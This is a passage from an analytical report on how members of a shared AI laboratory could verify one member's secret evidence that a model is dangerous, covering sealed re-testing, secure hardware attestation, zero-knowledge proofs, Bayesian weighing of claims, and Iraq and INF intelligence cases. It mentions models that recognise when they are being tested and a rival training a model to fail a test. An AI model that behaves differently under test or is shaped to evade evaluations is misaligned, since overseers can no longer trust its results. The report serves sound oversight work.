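The other members can repeat A's test on the copy saved on the 9th. To check what A's informant said about the Monday meeting, they can at most look for traces of what C's officials decided there.

Governments already check developers' findings by running their own tests. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos, a predecessor of Mythos 5, too dangerous to release, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that within a week the institute warned in a published evaluation that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

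A repeatable test can sometimes replace intelligence. Suppose A's informant says that C's scientists have discovered that their model can hack and are keeping quiet about it. If any member may nominate tests, A can nominate one that measures how well the model breaks into networks, and the laboratory's staff can run it. A high score is a reason to stop training, regardless of why A was suspicious, so A never has to explain its suspicion. C might still wonder why A chose that test that week. If each of the five members nominates ten tests a month and the staff run all 50 in random order, A's choice is much less noticeable. A would have to use its nominations every month, even when it suspected nothing.

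This works for facts about the model but not for C's plan to copy the weights, because testing a model cannot show what officials intend. A may also have a test that it does not want the laboratory's staff to read, since some of them are C's nationals. Four methods could still let the members rely on the test's result.

| Method | What goes in | What the members learn | Whom or what they must trust | What can still leak |
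|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral team in a sealed facility | The saved copy, A's test and a scoring rule | The team's signed result | The testers and the guards | Anything the testers remember |
| Secure hardware | The copy and the test, both encrypted | A score, with a record of what ran | The chip's maker | The score, and anything a flaw in the chip lets out |
| Information barrier | The copy, the test and an agreed threshold | Yes or no | Whoever built and checked the device | A little with each answer |
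| Zero-knowledge proof | A's test, which never leaves A, and the copy | That A's stated result is true | The mathematics and the software | Almost nothing beyond the result |

### A neutral team in a sealed facility

Having a neutral team repeat the test requires almost no new technology. The members choose testers from countries outside the laboratory and put them in a building with no outside connection and with guards from both A and C. The laboratory delivers the saved copy, and each member checks that it is the right one by computing its hash and comparing it with the hash the laboratory recorded on the 9th. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The testers run the task 20 times, score each attempt by the agreed rule and sign a one-page result. The prompts, transcripts and attack code stay locked in the building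 until the dispute is over.

Models answer differently each time, so a repetition will rarely match A's 14 successes exactly. If the copy's real success rate is 70 per cent, 20 new attempts will produce between 10 and 18 successes about 97 times in 100. If there are nine or fewer successes, the members should ask what was different from A's test.

The team may be less skilled than A's testers, who might have spent weeks finding prompts that work. It should still start with its own prompts, because a success would confirm the finding without exposing A's. If it fails, A can hand over its exact test for the team to run under the same seal. If that works, A was right and the team's own prompts were too weak. If it fails too, A has to explain why. The members could also check the team's skill beforehand by giving it an older model with known abilities that are hard to bring out. A team that misses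 those would probably miss new ones too.

Reproducing a finding is much stronger evidence than failing to reproduce it, because no number of failed attempts can prove that the model is harmless. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that nobody can yet put an upper limit on a model's capabilities. Current evaluation methods are also unreliable for models that increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

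The test itself may be hazardous, since the model writes attack code every time it succeeds. Staff can reduce the danger by planting flaws in software written for the test, so that code exploiting those flaws is useless elsewhere. In biology, the team could ask the model about a harmless organism instead of a pathogen. These substitutes make the result less convincing, because a model that finds planted flaws might still fail against real software.

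Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often replace them. They also warn that rivals would struggle to build a data centre they all trust to re-run parts of each other's work. The laboratory would need only one sealed building, to test a model that all five members already share.

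### Hardware that records which test ran

Secure hardware lets people run A's test without reading it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that hides programs and data even from the machine's owner. The chip can issue an attestation, a signed record of which program it loaded. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key from the chip's maker.

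*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how to test an AI model this way. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the test, both encrypted. The chip runs the test in its protected area, releases a single overall score, and signs a record linking the hashes of the model and the test to that score. In the laboratory, A would upload its test and the staff would upload the saved copy. C would see that the copy succeeded 14 times in 20 and could check the copy's hash, but would not see A's prompts.

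The system in *Attestable Audits* can run only smaller models or quantized ones, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. The developer then has to convince others that the reduced version closely approximates the full model. Such an audit could miss an ability that only the full model has.

The first demonstrations used no real secrets. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on private data, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the British institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how they used protected NVIDIA H100 chips to test a stand-in model, GPT-2, on biology data. Both the model and the data were already public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot therefore did not show two organisations protecting real confidential material from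 each other.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Its partners, including OpenMined and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, would test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and all the participants wanted the pilot to succeed. The pilot is good evidence that the method works between cooperating organisations, but weaker evidence that it would withstand an attack by C.

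Google wanted to keep the questions secret partly so that nobody could use them to improve a model's score before a test. A has the opposite worry, that C could use the questions to train the model to fail A's test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect testers' secrets particularly poorly.

Other organisations are working on the same problem. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, and OpenMined have agreed to study evaluations in which the model, data or test questions must stay confidential, sometimes for national security reasons. Microsoft already offers a service that runs a language model in protected hardware and lets outsiders check which versions of the model and software it has approved. *Making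 AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites such services as a sign that the technique is becoming practical.

### When a rival may have made the chip

Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false attestations, and the chip's maker may have kept a copy of the key or built in a backdoor. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

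A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a secure processor that sits with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It can report what the chip has done and enforce rules on what it does next. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rivals could trust this hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect commercial security designs to be too weak, because manufacturers plan for less determined attackers and hurry to release their chips. States could review an open design together, but they might miss a weakness in a design choice that looks harmless. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

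Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor. All the data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor could then falsify a result only if the other had a matching flaw. The laboratory could get some of this protection from ordinary machines by running A's test once on a machine from A's supplier and once on a machine from C's. Different chips may round numbers slightly differently, so the members would have to agree on how closely the scores should match. But this protects only the result. If C's machine can secretly copy data out, uploading the test gives it to C.

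Inspectors would also have to find chips that someone had compromised during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If an attacker compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. However, they note that an attacker may need only one compromised device to steal a model. The chance of testing that device is 0.1 per cent.

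The laboratory can check far more thoroughly because it may need only a few chips for a single test. Suppose it buys 100, chooses four at random for the test and lets A and C take the other 96 apart. If one of the 100 is bad, it has only a 4% chance of ending up in the test. This method helps less if the maker has put the same flaw in every chip, because the inspectors then have to recognise the flaw.

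### A device that answers only yes or no

C may be able to infer how good A's testers are from a score alone. An information barrier reveals less, because it examines the secret data and shows only an agreed answer.

Britain and Norway began building a device in 2007 to help inspectors check nuclear warheads. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that the device measures gamma rays from plutonium and works out the ratio of two forms of the metal, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. A government may regard the exact ratio in its warheads as secret, so the device shows only whether the ratio exceeds an agreed threshold. In 2012 the developers tried it on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland. They improved its calculations and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. By 2015 it could confirm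 weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments were still working out how to interpret its result for an unknown object in the field.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the warhead's owner must be sure the inspection device reveals no secrets, while the inspector must be sure its result comes from a real measurement. The owner will probably store the device between inspections and could tamper with it then. Agreeing on a threshold also tells the owner exactly how far it can cheat without failing.

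A barrier for A's test could be a sealed computer that shows a red light if the copy succeeds in at least ten of 20 attempts. C's engineers might then try to train a copy that succeeds only nine times. Repeated questions would also reveal more than the members intended. There are 21 possible scores, from 0 to 20, so if C could keep changing the threshold for the same attempts, it could roughly halve the possibilities each time and learn the exact score with at most five questions. The members should therefore fix one threshold before the test and allow one answer.

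### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In their scheme, an inspector has to confirm that a hidden object is identical to a warhead already known to be genuine, without learning how either is built.

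Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* uses a game to explain a protocol published in 2014. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 37. Out of Bob's sight, she puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He knew in advance that he would count 100 if Alice was honest, so he learns nothing from the count about how many marbles were in each cup.

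Now suppose the second cup holds 20. Alice could put 63 marbles in one bucket and 80 in the other, and hope that Bob pairs them with the right cups. He will do so half the time, and both buckets will then hold 100. Otherwise he will count 117 in one and 83 in the other and know that she has cheated. If they play five times with freshly filled buckets, her chance of escaping detection every time is 1 in 32. A failed attempt also lets Bob work out that the cups differ by 17 marbles, so cheating risks revealing part of her secret.

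In the real inspection, the marbles are neutrons that pass through the object, and the buckets are detectors in which neutrons form tiny bubbles. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version at Princeton and described it in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead and put a row of seven detectors behind them. For each arrangement of cubes, they added up the bubble counts from ten exposures. With nothing in the way, each detector's total would have been about 1,191.

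Suppose the genuine object lets through enough neutrons at one position to make 400 bubbles in the detector there. The owner preloads that detector with 791 bubbles, so the genuine object brings the total to 1,191, give or take about 35 by chance in an ideal experiment. A detector with no preload would show the same total if no object were there. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 600 bubbles brings the total to 1,391, and the inspector rejects it.

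When Philippe and colleagues tested an object identical to the original, the counts varied no more than chance would explain. The detectors clearly exposed three fakes: one with its cubes swapped from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A fourth fake, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to spot. Counts from a genuine object would vary that much about 13 times in 1,000, so the two sides might have to repeat the test before calling it a fake.

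They also calculated how often a cheat would succeed against an inspector comparing ten objects, one of them a trusted reference. Suppose the other nine are fakes, and the owner prepares nine sets of detectors to match them and one to match the reference. The inspector assigns the sets at random, so the reference gets its own set one time in ten. If a mismatch also goes unnoticed one time in ten, the cheat succeeds with a probability of 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1), or 19 per cent. If the inspector repeats the whole procedure with new sets, this falls to about 4 per cent.

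Before this experiment, scientists at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had found several weaknesses in the proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the comparison shows only that the objects match, so they could all be empty containers. The inspector therefore needs a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine, and has to keep track of it between inspections. Errors can also reveal an honest owner's secrets. If the object is slightly out of line with the detectors, some of its edges will show up in the counts. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector will see everything the owner put in the detectors beforehand. Each measurement might take up to several hours, so inspectors cannot repeat it as freely as a computer can.

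Marleau and colleagues also note that this kind of exchange convinces only the person who takes part. Bob knows he chose the buckets freely, but someone who hears about it later cannot rule out that he and Alice planned the result together. In the laboratory, A has to convince four members at once, so each of them should make some of the random choices.

The 2016 experiment used no nuclear material. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies digital zero-knowledge proofs to a different task, tracking declared warheads without revealing sensitive details of military operations. It describes a working prototype and a simulation of how two countries might use it.

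### Zero-knowledge proofs for language models

For an AI model, A would use software instead of detectors to prove a statement such as "I have a test, which I am not showing you, in which the model with this hash succeeds 14 times in 20". The other members could check the proof without seeing the prompts or running the model. They could all check the same file, so A would not have to convince them one at a time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the same idea to training, letting an auditor check a claim about a model's weights without seeing the weights or repeating the computation.

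Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) gives figures for two earlier systems. One took about 2,646 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) produced by a model with 7 billion weights. The other, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving each time a 13-billion-weight model ran. At zkLLM's speed, with one run per token, a 2,000-token answer would require about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

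A model might write 50,000 tokens while trying to break into a network, so 20 attempts would produce a million tokens. At 803 seconds a token, the proving alone would take one machine about 25 years. A thousand machines might finish in nine days, but frontier models are probably much larger than 13 billion weights, and A may have only a week.

Newer methods are faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check it. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can share the work. Checking the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds, though large models have many more layers.

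*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster proof. Recording the whole computation takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking selected parts of it takes 12. But the proof discloses those parts, including some of the model's weights and intermediate values. Disclosing weights would matter little in the laboratory, because all five members already have them. The intermediate values are a greater risk to A because they depend on A's prompts and might reveal something about them.

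A's test involves a simulated network as well as a model. If the proof covered only the model, A could feed the model false replies that made a failed attack look successful. A would have to include the simulated network in the proof, which would make the proof even slower to produce.

### How ready the verification papers think these methods are

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent ways for states to check each other's AI work in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure signs of activity such as electricity use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states would need little preparation to start using the three methods that rely on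 people, but a determined state could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and had not gone through formal peer review.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that most of the methods they examined would need years of research, but that engineers could probably design and test one kind of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In June 2026 Scher reviewed 28 ways to enforce a ban on certain AI research. He considered whistleblowing and interviews straightforward to introduce, but found that checking what chips are doing still needed significant research.

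These papers mostly ask how one state could check work in another state's data centres, which is a harder problem than A's. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. In the joint laboratory, the members know where the chips are and can inspect them in person. They already share the model, so the main thing A has to protect is its test. For a claim made now, a neutral team in a sealed building is the most dependable choice, and secure hardware could limit how much of the test the team sees. Zero-knowledge proofs are not yet practical for a long test on a frontier model.

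### A true result from a bad test

None of these methods shows that A chose a good test. A could put finished attack code in its secret prompt and ask the model to copy it out. If A's scoring rule counted this as a success, the model might score 20 out of 20, and a zero-knowledge proof of that score would be valid. Baker and colleagues make the same point about treaties, where states may verify that a model meets a technical rule and still have to work out whether the rule addresses the danger. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage.

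Somebody therefore has to read the test. Two cleared readers could examine A's prompts, the simulated network and the scoring rule, and then publish the test's hash. The hardware's attestation would show that the test they approved ran on the copy saved on the 9th. C would still have to trust the readers' judgement of the test, but would not have to take A's word for the result.

The readers should also have the laboratory run the test on an older model that the members already use and consider safe. If the older model succeeds about as often, A has not shown that the new copy adds to the danger, because either the older model is more dangerous than the members thought or the test is too easy. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 when it said that other public models could find the same software flaws. If the older model fails almost every time, C will find it much harder to dismiss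 A's result.

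## How much weight unseen evidence deserves

When no test can settle a claim, B, D and E have only A's word and perhaps a cleared reader's conclusion. How much they should believe A depends on how likely the danger seemed beforehand, and on how often A would make the same claim if there were no danger.

### What a bare claim is worth

Suppose that before A says anything, the members see a 5 per cent chance of a serious danger. Suppose also that A makes a halt claim in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of safe ones. In 1,000 cases, 50 are dangerous and A makes a claim in 45 of them. The other 950 are safe, and A makes a claim in 190. A is therefore right in 45 of its 235 claims, so a bare claim raises the chance of danger from 5 to about 19 per cent:

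> (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.045 ÷ 0.235 ≈ 0.19

A's false claims may be mistakes or bluffs. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that A is honest and makes a claim in only 5 per cent of safe cases. Otherwise, A wants to slow its rivals down and makes a claim in 50 per cent of safe cases. The average rate of false claims is still 20 per cent. A's bare claim would raise the members' estimate of the chance of danger to about 49 per cent if they knew that A was honest, but only to about 9 per cent if they knew that it was self-interested.

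B, D and E don't know whether A is self-interested or whether the training run is dangerous, but A's claim is evidence about both. A self-interested member makes claims far more often, so hearing one raises the chance that A is self-interested from 33 to about 74 per cent. The other members should worry more about the training run and also trust A less.

An independent check helps much more than a second assurance from A. Suppose a check confirms 80 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. It would confirm 36 of A's 45 true claims and nine or ten of its 190 false ones, so a confirmed claim has about a 79 per cent chance of being true. If the check does not confirm the claim, the chance falls back to its starting level of about 5 per cent.

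These figures hold only if the check would not repeat A's mistake. A sealed test of the model would probably avoid it, but allies who heard the story from A's informant would repeat it, so the chance stays at 19 per cent however many of them report the story.

### How long a halt the evidence can support

A halt is worthwhile when the chance of danger, multiplied by the loss the halt would avert, exceeds the loss it would cause. Suppose a halt averts a loss of 10 units if the danger is real. A brief halt that causes a loss of 1 unit is then worthwhile above a 10 per cent chance of danger, and a long one that causes a loss of 4 units is worthwhile above 40 per cent.

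| What the members have | Chance of danger | Average gain from a brief halt | Average gain from a long halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information from A | 5% | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| A's bare claim | 19% | +0.9 | −2.1 |
| A claim that the check confirms | 79% | +6.9 | +3.9 |
| A claim that the check does not confirm | 5% | −0.5 | −3.5 |

A's bare claim can therefore support a brief halt but not a long one, and it supports the brief halt only if A does not make such claims too often in safe cases. If A made them in 30 per cent of safe cases instead of 20, its bare claim would raise the chance of danger only to about 14 per cent. If A made them in more than about 43 per cent, the chance of danger would be below 10 per cent and the members should not stop even briefly on A's word. A bare claim could justify the long halt only if A made such claims in fewer than about 7 per cent of safe cases.

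The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the members had begun at 1 per cent, A's claim would have raised the chance only to about 4 per cent. If they had begun at 20 per cent, the claim would have raised it to 53 per cent, enough for a long halt on A's word alone. So members who already distrust C may accept a claim about it that they would have rejected about B.

Members can also agree on how likely the danger is but disagree about whether to stop, as Anthropic and the US government partly did over Fable 5. If C thinks the loss would be 5 units instead of 10, it should refuse a brief halt when the chance is below 20 per cent, and A's claim without evidence puts the chance just under that.

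The table assumes that a brief halt is long enough to avert the loss, for example because staff can secure the saved copies in three days. If it only postpones the loss, it helps only by giving the members time to run the check. They would then need 235 brief halts to find the 45 or 46 claims that justify a long one. With these numbers, that is worthwhile only if a brief halt does less than about three-quarters of a unit of harm. A pause on A's word should therefore do little harm, and the members should use it to secure what is at risk or to check the claim.

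### Whether people trust a secret because it is secret

The arithmetic assumes that the members judge A's evidence by its content. Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, psychologists at the University of Colorado, suspected that people also judge information by whether it is secret. In *Do You Wanna Know a Secret*, a New York Times article, Van Boven and Judd called this a "secrecy heuristic", a rule of thumb by which people take secrecy as a sign of quality.

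*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret* (Richey, 2013) reports that a team ran three experiments. In one, people made recommendations on hypothetical foreign policy questions, and the team tested whether they gave secret information more weight than public information.

Schneier (2013), in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, quotes researchers describing an experiment in which people read two real government papers from 1995. The papers took opposite sides on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified. Most people thought whichever paper had this label was more accurate and better reasoned. Because the choice was random, differences between the papers cannot explain the result.

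In the other, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan, written by members of the National Security Council, which advises the US president. Some people heard that the memo had been secret and others that it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the council had acted more wisely in relying on it.

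The effect was modest. Richey gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11. A half-point gap might change a close decision, but the averages do not show how many people would have decided differently. A commenter on Schneier's post who had read the full paper said the researchers chose obscure topics so that participants would not already have opinions. B's delegate, who has watched A and C quarrel for years, may be harder to sway.

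Whether the participants made a mistake is also debatable. A comment below Richey's article questioned the term "heuristic" because a bias should make people wrong considerably more often than right. The comment was signed Dick Heuer, the name of a former CIA officer known for his work on analysts' biases. Officials may well be franker in a secret memo than in a press release, so the label could be a reasonable clue to candour. But it cannot improve the reasoning in the document, which was identical for both groups in the Taiwan experiment.

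One team ran all three experiments, and it would be useful for others to repeat them with people who read intelligence for a living. Those people may show the same effect. National Intelligence University (2023), a US government college for intelligence staff, describes a strong preference in American agencies for classified over open sources, which at times reduces accuracy. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) studies a related effect with two survey experiments on nationally representative samples. It argues that statements from unnamed officials can increase public support for using force, because people infer that the policy will succeed.

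A laboratory could reduce the effect by removing the secrecy markings from A's file before giving it to cleared readers. The readers could then write down how convincing they would find the information in a newspaper before they discuss its source.

### Iraq in 2003

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He said that "solid sources" backed every statement. In the University of Chicago's *When Governments Share Their Secrets and When They Don't*, Austin Carson, who developed the theory of the disclosure dilemma with Allison Carnegie, recalled the speech as a piece of theatre. George Tenet, the CIA director, sat directly behind Powell, which PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report* calls an apparent sign of support.

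After the invasion of Iraq, American search teams found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical ones and no revived nuclear programme. President Bush appointed a commission to find out why the intelligence agencies had been so mistaken. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* found that nearly the only thing the agencies had got right was that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the United Nations' range limit.

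Virtually everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons factories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his account fitted what they already believed. Serious doubts about him arose within the agencies before the speech, but nobody told Powell, who was then trying to remove doubtful claims from his text. The speech also used a report from another source whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The agencies had no general rule requiring anyone to recall a report after its source turned out to be a liar.

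The commission also found that daily briefings to the president made the evidence seem to be mounting when several reports came from the same source. In the laboratory, A could mislead B just as badly without lying by sending five reports that all came from one informant.

The case for a nuclear programme depended largely on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But they had the same material and exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said it wanted them for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. In the commission's view, the analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove. They had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had hidden weapons before, but they counted that history twice, first as a reason to expect a hidden programme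 and then as a reason to dismiss evidence against one.

Some of Powell's own staff had objected. On 31 January the State Department's intelligence analysts listed 38 doubtful claims in a draft of the speech, and the speechwriters removed or changed 28 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) sets Powell's words about the tubes beside a second memo, dated 3 February, in which the analysts described a claim about them as their key remaining concern. Powell made the claim anyway, and the Council heard a confident case without learning of the dispute.

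Two Senate inquiries help show what a cleared reader would have needed to see. In 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that most of the main judgements in the agencies' 2002 estimate went beyond the raw reports or lacked support in them. In 2008 it compared speeches by Powell and others with hundreds of finished intelligence analyses (Arms Control Association, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). It found that the available intelligence supported most statements about Iraq's weapons, but that officials had left out the internal debate (Taipei Times, 2008). The committee's chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, was harsher about the case for war as a whole, saying that the administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or "even non-existent" (FAS, *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*).

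A reader who compared Powell's statements on weapons only with the finished analyses would therefore have approved most of the statements. To find the weaknesses, the reader would have needed the raw reports, the analysts' objections and a way to ask who had met Curveball. A's cleared readers should get all three.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The United States was slower to reveal its evidence when it accused Russia of breaking the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials raised their suspicions with Russia privately in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014, without naming the missile.

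American officials told Russia more than they told the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists what they said they had supplied: Russia's own designation for the vehicle that carried the launcher, the names of the companies involved, and the history and coordinates of the tests. Russia could use such details to check its own records, but also to work out what the Americans had been watching. The two governments discussed the matter at a treaty meeting in November 2016 and made no progress.

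On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, a White House official, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. A year later Daniel Coats explained how the United States thought Russia had disguised it, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each set of tests might look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

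The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that the need to protect sources and methods probably explains the earlier silence. To show that both launchers had fired the same missile, the United States would presumably have needed advanced techniques such as intercepting the signals a missile sends during a test.

Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* reports that Coats then went to Brussels to brief NATO officials. On 4 December 2018, NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in violation of the treaty, more than four years after the United States had publicly accused it. Their support is some evidence that the claim was sound, since the United States had reportedly shown European allies some of the intelligence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because allies also have political reasons to agree, and several foreign intelligence services had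 shared the American mistake about Iraq.

Russia's behaviour may be better evidence. According to Coats, it denied any wrongdoing for years and kept asking for information that would reveal how the United States had detected the missile. It did not admit that the missile existed until the Americans had published its name, and then it said that the range was within the limit. A state that had broken the treaty might well behave like this, but an innocent one might also ask for details and refuse to discuss a secret missile until its accuser named it. This account also comes from Coats, who was himself making the accusation. Search teams settled the question of Iraq's weapons, but no outside inspectors ever settled the missile's range.

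Powell's speech was more detailed than the early American statements about Russia, so the amount of detail is a poor guide to truth. A better test is whether the accused could show that a detail was wrong and whether the accuser would accept the correction. Russia could have tried to rebut the test history by showing what it had fired from the fixed launcher, but Coats says it refused to answer questions about those tests. Iraq's explanation for the tubes later turned out to be right, but American analysts had treated it as further evidence of deceit.

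A could plan a similar series of releases, first describing the kind of transfer it fears and naming the server later. But releasing evidence in stages gives the other side time to act. Russia had armed several battalions with the missile by late 2018, and C could copy the weights in a night. A would therefore have to agree the stages with its intelligence service before making a claim.

### Keeping claims honest

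Members can reduce false claims by making A commit to statements that others can check later. A should state how likely it thinks the danger is as a number, because "reliable information" can mean almost anything. It should say separately how firm the basis for that number is. For example, A might put the chance that C plans a theft at 60 per cent but admit that one more report could change its mind. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, call this firmness confidence, and found that different ways of describing it each affected how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions.

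The members should expect such numbers to be too extreme. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied about 2,000 national security officials and found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". One can test for overconfidence by collecting all the judgements that someone rated 70 per cent likely and checking whether about 70 per cent of them came true.

A scoring rule can reward A for saying what it believes. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated chance and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose A believes there is a 60 per cent chance of danger. If it says so, it can expect a score of 0.24. If it exaggerates and says 90 per cent, it can expect 0.33. A may still exaggerate if it values the halt more than its score.

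Each claim should also include any written dissent by A's analysts, at least in the version that cleared readers see. The Council would have learned more about Powell's evidence from the State Department's 38 objections than from another satellite picture. A could respond by telling its analysts to stop writing down their doubts, so the readers should ask A directly for whatever contradicts the claim. The Senate committee had to do this in October 2003, months after it had received 15,000 pages of assessments and the reports behind them. The agencies produced the contradictory material about a month later.

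A track record would help the members estimate how often A makes false claims, but a single false claim is weak evidence of dishonesty. In the example, even an honest member's claims are wrong about half the time, because serious dangers are rare. The members would learn more by comparing the number of claims A makes with the number of occasions on which it could have made one. Over ten such occasions, the honest member would make four or more claims about 1 per cent of the time, and the self-interested member about 86 per cent of the time. A self-interested member could escape notice by making fewer claims, but the others would then lose less work.

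However, ten occasions might take years to accumulate. Friedman notes that important security events are rare and that the main judgements about them are often secret. A successful halt also can't be shown to have worked, because if the staff secure the saved copies and C never takes them, nobody can tell whether C dropped a real plan or never had one.

For this reason, somebody should later audit A's evidence to check what A knew when it made the claim and whether it described that fairly. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) shows how auditors might do this. Over a year, the committee's staff studied more than 30,000 pages of documents and interviewed over 200 people. They tried to ignore what the search teams had found in Iraq until they had finished analysing the earlier intelligence,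 because a conclusion can turn out right or wrong however carefully the analyst worked.

A could seal its file on the day of the claim and give the members the file's hash, so that they could detect any later change. It should first add a long random string to the file, because otherwise C could guess the contents of a short report, hash each guess and look for a match. A could keep the file secret until the informant was safe, or until a date the members had fixed in advance, and then open it to auditors who had not judged the original claim.

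A hash cannot show what A left out of the file. Auditors would also need to search A's other records on the subject, and A might refuse. The White House would not let the Senate committee see the president's daily intelligence briefs, so the committee could not fully determine whether the agencies had properly passed on their judgements. The later presidential commission had access to the briefs on Iraq's weapons and found the misleading repetition in them. The members should write the auditors' access into the founding agreement, because A will have least reason to grant it after making a doubtful claim.

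They also have to decide what happens to a member that the auditors catch bluffing. Suppose a false halt is worth 2 units to A, and auditors would detect a bluff half the time. The penalty would have to exceed 4 units to deter A. If auditors also mistook an honest error for a bluff one time in ten, an honest but mistaken member would lose 0.4 units on average under the same penalty, which might discourage it from reporting a real danger. A suitable penalty would be to stop granting A pauses on its word alone, since A could still obtain a halt whenever an independent check supported its claim.

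If A learns during a halt that its source has lied, it should also have to tell the laboratory immediately, without waiting for an audit. The readers could then decide whether the remaining evidence still justified stopping, and A would have no excuse for leaving a discredited report in the file.

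## One procedure applied to three halt claims

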